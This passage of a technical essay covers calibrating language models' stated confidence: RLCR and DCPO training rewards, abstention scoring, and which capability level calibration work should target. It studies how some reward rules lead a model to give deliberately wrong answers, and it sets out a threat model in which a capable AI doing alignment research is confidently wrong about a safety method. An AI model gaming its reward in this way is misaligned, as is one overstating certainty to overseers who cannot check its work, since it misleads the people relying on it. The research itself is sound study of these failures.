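The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 0.6 and 0.20 if it states 1. For an answer with a 30% chance, it is at most 0.09.

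Both parts of the reward are necessary. If training scored only confidence, a model could get a perfect score by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way after it had already learned to answer well, and its accuracy fell to zero. Hathidara's agent training also uses squared error and keeps a separate reward for completing the task.

The choice of scoring rule also matters. With log loss in place of squared error, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets a reward of zero, which is higher than the expected reward for an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success. In a toy guessing task, the model trained with log loss learned to give an invalid answer nearly every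 time. It didn't do this on ordinary questions, but it was slightly less accurate than the squared-error version.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, alone and with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the answers. "New tasks" are averages over six other question sets:

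| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward + judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, accuracy and ECE add up to 1.00 in both settings, so the model stated close to full confidence in nearly every answer. RLCR lowered its confidence and made it more informative. But an ECE of 0.21 on new tasks is still high, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in contradictory answers to the same question.

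RLCR's advantage over a separate judge was smaller in mathematics. After training on 15,000 maths problems, both had an ECE of 0.10 on maths questions, but the judge's AUROC was 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. A short round of instruction tuning on written analyses of uncertainty raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 but lowered its accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, mostly because the model started putting stray numbers in its answers. An extra instruction in the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

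Most of the benefit comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, far below the ordinary model's 0.37. Asking the ordinary model for an analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34. The analysis also more than doubled the average reply length, from 113 tokens to 249.

RLCR also did better than training with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as Kalai and colleagues' grading with a stated threshold of 0.5. A model trained with this reward had an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA when it had to answer every question. Training with it only helps a model learn whether its chance of success is above or below one half, and many uses require a finer estimate.

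### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, object that RLCR improves calibration at the expense of accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO, using either the ordinary reward or RLCR. Here are the results when both versions had to state their confidence:

| Problem set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, ordinary | ECE, RLCR |
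|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% | 0.105 | 0.051 |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0% | 75.0% | 0.277 | 0.143 |
| AMC 2024 | 58.9% | 60.5% | 0.370 | 0.132 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% | 0.515 | 0.224 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% | 0.593 | 0.134 |
| Average | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.372 | 0.139 |

RLCR was less accurate only on the two hardest sets. These have 30 problems each, so a difference of 7 points is about two problems. The average loss looks larger in the paper because the paper also compares RLCR with an ordinary model that didn't have to state its confidence and scored 60.4%. On programming problems, RLCR was less accurate on all three sets, by 1.3 points on the easiest and by 3.0 and 5.3 points on the harder two.

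Ma and colleagues attribute such losses to a conflict between making correct replies more likely and reducing overconfidence. They prove that these goals push the model's weights in opposing directions if correct replies come with higher confidence than wrong ones. In that case, making correct replies more likely also raises average confidence, whereas reducing overconfidence requires lowering it.

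But the proof ignores the fact that higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Let c be mean confidence and a be accuracy, and suppose the calibration penalty is (c − a)². With both effects included, the overlap between the two directions is:

2(c − a) × [Var(correctness) − Cov(correctness, confidence)]

For an overconfident model, this is positive whenever confidence varies less than correctness, so the two goals support each other. In the paper's GRPO run, the variance of the model's confidence fell to about 0.001, while the variance of correctness is 0.24 for a model that is right 40% of the time.

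Another possible explanation for the losses on the hardest sets is that RLCR gives a model little extra reward for solving hard problems when it correctly states low confidence on them. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer receives 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q², a difference of 2q. The difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1, whereas under the ordinary reward it is always 1. However, GRPO normally rescales rewards within each group, which may offset part of the effect.

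Either explanation is a reason to reward the answer and the confidence separately. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, does this in four steps:

1. The model attempts each problem eight times and states a confidence after each attempt.
2. The reasoning and answer get the ordinary reward of 1 or 0.
3. The confidence gets a penalty equal to its distance from a target, which is halfway between the share of the eight attempts that were right and the result of this attempt (1 or 0).
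4. Each reward changes only the probabilities of the tokens it applies to.

The target is the average of an attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the group's success rate. If six of eight attempts are right, the target is 0.875 for a right attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one. Including the success rate makes the target less noisy than a single result. Zhang and colleagues' distillation correction uses the success rate alone.

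DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 across the five maths sets. Its advantage over RLCR is therefore mostly in accuracy, although its AUROC was also higher on AIME 2024 (0.914 compared with 0.823) and AIME 2025 (0.951 compared with 0.621). When the researchers kept the same targets but combined the rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

DCPO's penalty uses absolute distance, which is not a proper scoring rule. If the model can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones in the example above, the true chance of being right is 0.75, but the penalty is lowest at a confidence of 0.875. The paper's theorem that the method leads to the right confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover this penalty. Squared distance would avoid the problem.

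Damani and colleagues also tried training confidence separately, but it worked worse than RLCR. They started with a model that had finished ordinary reinforcement learning and applied the squared-error reward only to its analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.08 and AUROC 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the DCPO results, since DCPO trains the answer and the confidence at the same time. Confidence may be harder to repair once a model has become nearly certain of everything.

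### Costs, access and capability

All of these repairs require answers that someone has graded or a program can check. The fourth column gives the reduction in ECE on question sets that were not used in the repair. For RLCR, the reduction is relative to ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Repair | Data | Access and cost | ECE on new tasks | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | A set of graded questions | Option probabilities; almost free | 12% to 74% lower | 7–13 |
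| Fine-tuning on right answers | 3,000 questions | Model weights; a short run on two GPUs | 43% to 83% lower | 7–8 |
| Training a judge | 1,000 to 20,000 graded answers | Weights of the judge only; 1 to 3 GPU-days | Usually lower, with exceptions | 7–13 |
| RLCR | 15,000 to 20,000 questions | Model weights; full reinforcement learning, 32 replies per question | 41% to 58% lower | 7–8 |
| DCPO | Checkable maths or programming problems | Model weights; full reinforcement learning, 8 replies per question | Tested only within the same field | 8–14 |

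The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the repairs. Leng and colleagues also used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to test their reward methods, which need preferences instead of right answers. Models of that size are much smaller than current leading systems, so the results may not carry over.

Few of these experiments compare a repair across levels of capability. Ma and colleagues come closest, because they also trained two other models on the same maths problems. These are averages over the five sets:

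| Model | Accuracy, DCPO | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, RLCR | ECE, DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1% | 0.550 | 0.334 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.8% | 0.372 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.5% | 0.217 | 0.140 | 0.135 |

Both repairs helped all three models, but the weakest one still had a high ECE. The table can't show which model benefited most, because the ECE figures may not be comparable. Qwen3 8B's ordinary-reward ECE was measured from stated confidence, and the same model's ECE was only 0.248 when measured from token probabilities. Ma and colleagues don't specify which measure of confidence they used for the other two models. The comparison is also limited because the two Qwen models are close in accuracy and Llama 3.1 8B comes from another family.

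Kapoor and colleagues' trained judges had a similar problem with very weak models. On one test, apparently of programming, LLaMA 2 7B was right 3.2% of the time and Mistral 7B 27.4%. Training raised AUROC to 0.80 for LLaMA and 0.85 for Mistral. ECE fell from 0.702 to 0.214 for Mistral but rose from 0.410 to 0.464 for LLaMA. The trained LLaMA judge could separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its confidence was far too high for a task the model almost always failed. Zhang and colleagues' distillation correction instead left their smallest model underconfident.

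## Should calibration work focus on mid-capability systems?

Researchers have tested most calibration repairs on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and have rarely compared the benefits for weak, middling and strong systems. One argument for working on mid-capability systems first has three premises:

1. A system that knows nothing about a subject can decline every question about it.
2. A system that knows nearly everything about the subject seldom errs, so it can answer every question.
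3. A system that knows part of the subject can't rely on either policy. It has to tell the questions it can answer from those it can't.

Kalai and colleagues support the first premise in OpenAI's 2025 summary of their work. They point out that a small model that knows no Māori can simply say "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas one that knows some has to work out how sure it is. They add that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. But they use the example to argue that small models can avoid false statements, and don't say which systems calibration work should start with.

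Few people, if any, seem to argue for starting with mid-capability systems. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) asks for benchmarks that report results separately for questions inside and outside a model's abilities, but doesn't say which systems need calibration work most. Benchmarks can already reward models for declining questions that have no answer in the given setting, such as the current time when the model has no clock. Ravikumar considers it an open problem to do the same for questions that only some models can answer.

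Weak systems also don't always decline when given the option. In SimpleQA results from 2024, which Ravikumar reprints, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku each answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer 75%, but GPT-4o mini declined only 1%.

### What telling questions apart is worth

In an invented example, a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. The system is right on 95% of the questions it knows and 15% of the others. Answering a known question scores an average of 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.80 points, and answering an unknown one scores an average of 0.15 − 3 × 0.85 = −2.40.

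If k is the share of questions that the system knows, the average scores are:

- always answering: 0.80k − 2.40(1 − k)
- never answering: 0
- answering only known questions: 0.80k

| Share known | Always answering | Answering only known questions | Gain over the better fixed policy | Gain over always answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2.28 |
| 50% | −0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
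| 95% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The system that knows half the questions gains the most from calibration when the baseline is the better-scoring of two fixed policies, always answering or never answering. If the baseline is always answering, the weakest system gains the most. This second baseline is often closer to how people use models, because many released models rarely abstain.

The weakest system can get most of its gain from calibration alone, without discriminating between questions. If its confidence in every answer matched its average accuracy of 19%, it would stop answering and recover 2.24 of the 2.28 points. The system that knows half the questions would recover 0.80 points by stopping, but the other 0.40 requires discrimination. For the strongest system, the whole gain of 0.12 requires discrimination. So a repair that only lowers average confidence could be nearly sufficient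 for a very weak system and almost useless for a strong one.

### Where the gain peaks

When the system can answer fewer than 75% of the questions correctly, never answering is the better fixed policy. Answering only the questions it can get right then gains 0.80 points for each one, so the gain rises with k, the share of such questions. Above 75%, always answering is the better fixed policy, and the gain is 2.40 points for each question the system would have got wrong but now declines, so the gain falls as k rises. The gain peaks at 75%, where it averages 0.60 points per question.

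The peak moves if wrong answers lose more points. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, a known question is worth 0.50 points and an unknown one −7.50. The two fixed policies then score the same when k is 7.5/8, or about 94%. The system that knows 95% of the questions now gains 0.375 points per question, compared with 0.25 for the one that knows half.

The location of the peak follows from the confidence threshold above which answering beats abstaining. Ravikumar credits the threshold to Chow (1970) and gives a general form that allows any score for abstaining:

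p* = (score for abstaining − score for a wrong answer) / (score for a right answer − score for a wrong answer)

Always answering and never answering are equally good when the system's overall accuracy is exactly p*, and that is where telling questions apart gains the most:

| Points lost per error | p*, and accuracy at the peak | Share known at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 44% | 0.39 |
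| 3 | 75% | 75% | 0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | 94% | 0.47 |

The argument therefore supports focusing on mid-capability systems when the penalty for errors is fairly small, and on strong systems when it is large. Abstaining can also carry a penalty, for example because the user then has to pay an expert. If abstaining loses half a point and an error loses 3, p* falls to 62.5%, and the peak moves down to a system that knows about 59% of the questions.

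The example assumes that the system recognises every known question. Suppose instead that it recognises 80% of the known questions and misclassifies 20% of the unknown ones as known. With an error penalty of 3, answering only the questions it classifies as known then beats both always answering and always abstaining only if between 43% and 92% of the questions are known. For the system with 5% known questions, even a question classified as known has only a 29% chance of a right answer, so the system should still abstain. For the system with 95%, a question classified as unknown still has an 81% chance, so the system should answer anyway. Since real confidence estimates are far from perfect, this strengthens the argument for focusing on mid-capability systems.

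But a system with middling accuracy can benefit from separating easy questions from hard ones only if some questions are easier for it than others. If it has a 50% chance of answering every question correctly, it could benefit only from recognising its individual wrong answers.

### The same split in real results

Ravikumar rescored eight models' SimpleQA results with a penalty of 1 or 2 points for each error. These are five of them, starting with the one that abstained most, with scores per 100 questions:

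| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Right | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.3% | 19.6% | 5.1% | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 36.1% | 28.9% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| o1-preview | 9.2% | 48.1% | 42.7% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.2% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.9% | 90.5% | 8.6% | −81.9 | −172.4 |

All eight models scored below zero with either penalty, so each would have done better by never answering. Ravikumar also cites the benchmark AA-Omniscience, where a model loses 1 point per error and only three of 36 models scored above zero in 2025. Some newer models do better. The figures Live in the Future lists for GPT-5.5 imply a score of about 20.

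With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, GPT-4o mini would have gained 90.5 points on SimpleQA and o1-preview 48.1 if each had withheld all its wrong answers and kept its right ones. But GPT-4o mini would have ended only 8.6 points above never answering, compared with 42.7 for o1-preview. The weaker model therefore had more to gain over its actual behaviour, while the more accurate one had more to gain over the sensible fixed policy of never answering, as in the invented example. These gains are upper limits, because no confidence estimate can identify every lucky guess.

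The term "mid-capability systems" is also ambiguous as a recommendation for where to focus. In these results, the most accurate of the eight models, o1-preview, answered less than half of the questions correctly, so even the strongest system was mid-capability on this task. The same is true of many agents, such as the leading models that failed most of Kaddour and colleagues' software tasks.

The argument could therefore mean that developers should work on cheaper, middle-ranking models, or on the tasks their best model gets right about as often as p* requires. The worked example supports only the second reading, because it uses the share of questions a system knows and does not involve the system's rank among others.

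Models with middling accuracy are also easier to study, because they produce plenty of both right and wrong answers to compare. A model that is 50% accurate makes 500 errors in 1,000 questions, while one that is 95% accurate would need about 10,000 questions to make as many. This is a good reason to develop calibration fixes on mid-capability systems, but it doesn't show that those systems cause the most harm or that the fixes will work on others.

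### The case for the weakest systems

The weakest systems usually have the largest measured gap between stated confidence and accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* found that controlling for accuracy can change which model looks better calibrated, but the raw gap still misleads people who take a model's confidence literally.

Small models are also cheap to run, which makes them attractive for large volumes of routine work, such as sorting messages or extracting facts from documents. In such work, a program may process thousands of answers before a person reads any, so even errors that each do little harm can add up.

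The remedy can also be simple. A developer can correct the model's average confidence, as temperature scaling does, or block the model from subjects where it is nearly always wrong. In the worked example, this alone recovers 98% of the possible gain for the weakest system. Sending those questions to a stronger model may be better still, and it removes the need to repair the weak model's confidence on them.

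However, a simple remedy works only if the developer knows which subjects the model is weak in. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes earlier work by Kamath et al., who found that a model's raw confidence can be unreliable when the subject or style of the questions changes. They trained a separate predictor of errors, and including examples of unfamiliar questions helped. A correction based on English trivia may therefore leave a model far too confident on medical questions in another language.

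A guaranteed limit on errors can also be misleading if a system declines many questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* discusses conformal abstention, a statistical method for limiting the probability that a system gives a wrong answer. The limit applies to all questions asked, including those the system declines. A weak model that declines 90% of questions and gets half of the rest wrong gives wrong answers to only 5% of all questions, but half of the answers users receive are wrong. The method also assumes that new questions are like those used to set the limit.

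Users may also lose more when a weak model abstains, because it may not be able to give a useful partial answer instead. Ravikumar describes an experiment by Suleymanov and colleagues in which a program flagged sensitive passages in models' answers and had the models revise them. GPT-5 rewrote the passages, and its answers became 110 characters longer on average. Smaller models shortened theirs by 50% to 73%, often until they were useless. This is only indirect evidence, because the models were removing sensitive information rather than expressing uncertainty. But if a weak model also deletes everything when it is unsure, calibrating its confidence will make it safer but not much more useful.

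Abstention may hurt some groups of users more than others. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that declines medical questions in Swahili because it isn't competent to answer them. Declining is the right choice, but Swahili speakers then get less help than English speakers, and an overall abstention rate wouldn't show the difference. He recommends comparing the model's abstention rate and its accuracy on answered questions across groups, using questions of equal difficulty.

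### The case for the strongest systems

The strongest systems make fewer errors on most tasks, but each error may do more harm because people may check their work less and give them longer, more important tasks, some of which nobody else in the organisation could easily check. The worked example supports this argument when stakes are high. When each error loses 9 points, the gain is greatest for a system that can correctly answer about 94% of the questions.

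More capable models still need to abstain sometimes. Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy can never reach 100% in real use, because some questions have no available answer, whatever the model's size, search tools or reasoning ability. Ravikumar cites a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues that a system that always answers, and gives consistent answers to different wordings of the same question, will be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problem, including one in basic arithmetic. Ravikumar doesn't claim that current models meet the theorem's definition of consistency, so the theorem sets a limit in principle and doesn't predict error rates.

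Training for reasoning may even make models worse at abstaining. Ravikumar reports that Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstention on 20 datasets and found it was 24% worse on average after reasoning training, though they compared only two pairs of models. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, reinforcement learning on school maths problems made a model more likely to call software tools that weren't available, even though the training included no tools. If these effects also occur in leading models, the training that makes them strong could also be making their confidence less reliable.

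Some people who work on AI safety have a more serious worry about AI systems that do alignment research, meaning research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The feared sequence is:

1. Developers ask a capable system to design or assess a method for making a more powerful successor safe.
2. The system is wrong about the method but very sure that it works.
3. The developers can't check the work well enough to find the mistake.
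4. They build the successor, and the method fails.

This can happen even if the system has no bad intentions. It could believe its conclusion, so searching its internal activations for hidden knowledge of the mistake might find nothing.

Sceptics reply that a system capable of such research would notice its overconfidence after a few failed predictions and lower its estimates. If it didn't, it would keep wasting effort on approaches that don't work, and might never become good enough at research to be dangerous. They also think overconfidence is easy to correct by lowering every estimate.

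An AI could be well calibrated on coding but overconfident about safety research, because it may learn much sooner whether its code was right. A program can test a piece of code in minutes, but a method for controlling a much more powerful system may not get a realistic test until that system exists. Existing experiments make this difference in calibration plausible. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, several models learned from failures while others hardly did. Training on one kind of question also often improves calibration much less on another. Lowering all of the AI's estimates by the same amount would still leave it unable to tell its good safety proposals from its bad ones.

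Even if overconfidence is easy to correct, a developer still has to choose to correct it. A well-calibrated system might report that it needs another year to solve a safety problem, which a company in a close race may not want to hear. Another objection is that overconfidence is useful if a system has bad aims, because the system might attempt something harmful too early and fail where people can see it. But this is a weak reason to leave systems overconfident, since a failed attempt could still do serious damage and overconfidence would also make well-intentioned systems less reliable.

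Developers could try to train for this with forecasting, by having a system predict clinical trial results, company earnings or the outcome of a change to a program, and then scoring its predictions. These tasks provide many outcomes to learn from, but it is unclear whether the skill would carry over to judging the system's own research. The worry is therefore a good reason to study the strongest systems on tasks without quick feedback, though nobody has measured how likely the feared sequence is.

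### Volume, cost, detection and price

To compare these cases, one needs to estimate the harm at each level of capability and what it would cost to reduce it. A simple estimate of the harm is:

harm = questions asked × share with a confident error × share of those errors that nobody notices × cost per unnoticed error

The figures below are invented too:

| | Weak system | Middling system | Strong system |
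|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per month | 10 million | 5 million | 2 million |
| Confident errors | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Share unnoticed | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per unnoticed error | $0.10 | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Harm per month | $60,000 | $187,500 | $400,000 |

The strong system does the most harm here, although it makes the fewest errors. But if each unnoticed error by the weak system cost $1 instead of $0.10, the weak system would do the most harm, at $600,000.

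Including the cost of the repair can also change the order. Suppose a repair halves the harm at every level and costs $10,000 for the weak system, $50,000 for the middling one and $200,000 for the strong one. In the first month, each dollar spent would then prevent about $3.00 of harm with the weak system, $1.90 with the middling one and $1.00 with the strong one. The weak system would be the best place to start, even though it causes the least harm.

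Real values for most of these quantities are missing. None of the calibration studies described so far reports how many questions people ask of weak, middling and strong systems, or how much harm the resulting errors cause. The experiments on whether readers notice errors don't show how readers' detection rate changes with system capability either.

The harm from an error is especially hard to summarise in one number. Kalai and colleagues say a test's penalty for wrong answers would ideally match the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Ravikumar suggests publishing each model's score at a range of penalties, so that a hospital and a games company could each use the ranking that fits how harmful errors are in their own work. This would help buyers choose a model, but someone who funds calibration work would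 still need to know how much of the models' use falls at each level of harm.

The effort needed to correct calibration is better documented, and it may be small for simple corrections. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence in four models had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for calibrated confidence based on token probabilities. Calibrated confidence was also a better predictor of abstention than the raw token probabilities. Adding stated confidence improved the prediction further, even when stated confidence had been calibrated too. Combining the two signals may be an easy way to get more information from a finished model, if its developer gives access to token probabilities.

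Some calibration work benefits systems at every capability level. A developer can use the same reward for stated confidence on a small model and a large one, and Kapoor and colleagues found that one model can learn to judge another's answers. Benchmarks that penalise errors would affect all developers. The choice of capability level matters more for repairs that developers have to repeat for each model, such as collecting graded answers on its typical tasks. Those repairs also lose their value when a newer model replaces it, so improving the training recipe may be a better use of effort than correcting a single system.

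Current evidence gives no good reason to limit calibration work to mid-capability models, and it makes more sense to choose where to focus by task. Where a model performs very poorly, the better remedy is a simple correction to its average confidence, or a different model. Better discrimination helps most on tasks where accuracy is close to p*. In high-stakes work, these are tasks that strong systems usually get right.

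### What data would settle the allocation

Four kinds of measurement would make it possible to replace the invented numbers:

- **Use:** Developers could publish counts of questions by model and type of task, without revealing any conversations. The counts would have to include automated use, where one request from a person may lead to hundreds of model calls.
- **Success rates on real questions:** Researchers could run each model many times on the same sample of users' questions, and estimate its chance of success on each. This would show what share of the questions a model knows, and whether its middling accuracy comes from a mix of easy and hard questions or from uncertainty about all of them.
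- **Consequences:** Organisations could track a random sample of answers to find out which errors people noticed, how long correction took and what the remaining errors cost. They would also need to record the cost of unnecessary abstentions.
- **Effects of repair:** Researchers could apply the same repair to weak, middling and strong models with similar post-training, then test them on new tasks. They would need to report AUROC as well as ECE, because a lower average confidence helps weak systems much more than strong ones.

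The comparison would also need to account for how often each model answers. Ravikumar warns that a model looks better calibrated if it answers only when it is confident, so calibration figures are strictly comparable only between models that attempt the same share of questions. Until researchers can measure each model's knowledge directly, he suggests grouping questions by subject or visible difficulty and reporting error intervals wherever two groups are close.

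A trial with real users could then test the allocation. An organisation that already uses several models could spend the same amount on repairing each one's calibration, randomly assign similar tasks to the original and repaired versions, and compare the cost of unnoticed errors and abstentions. Further money would be best spent on the model where that cost fell most, which could well differ between a hospital and a help desk.
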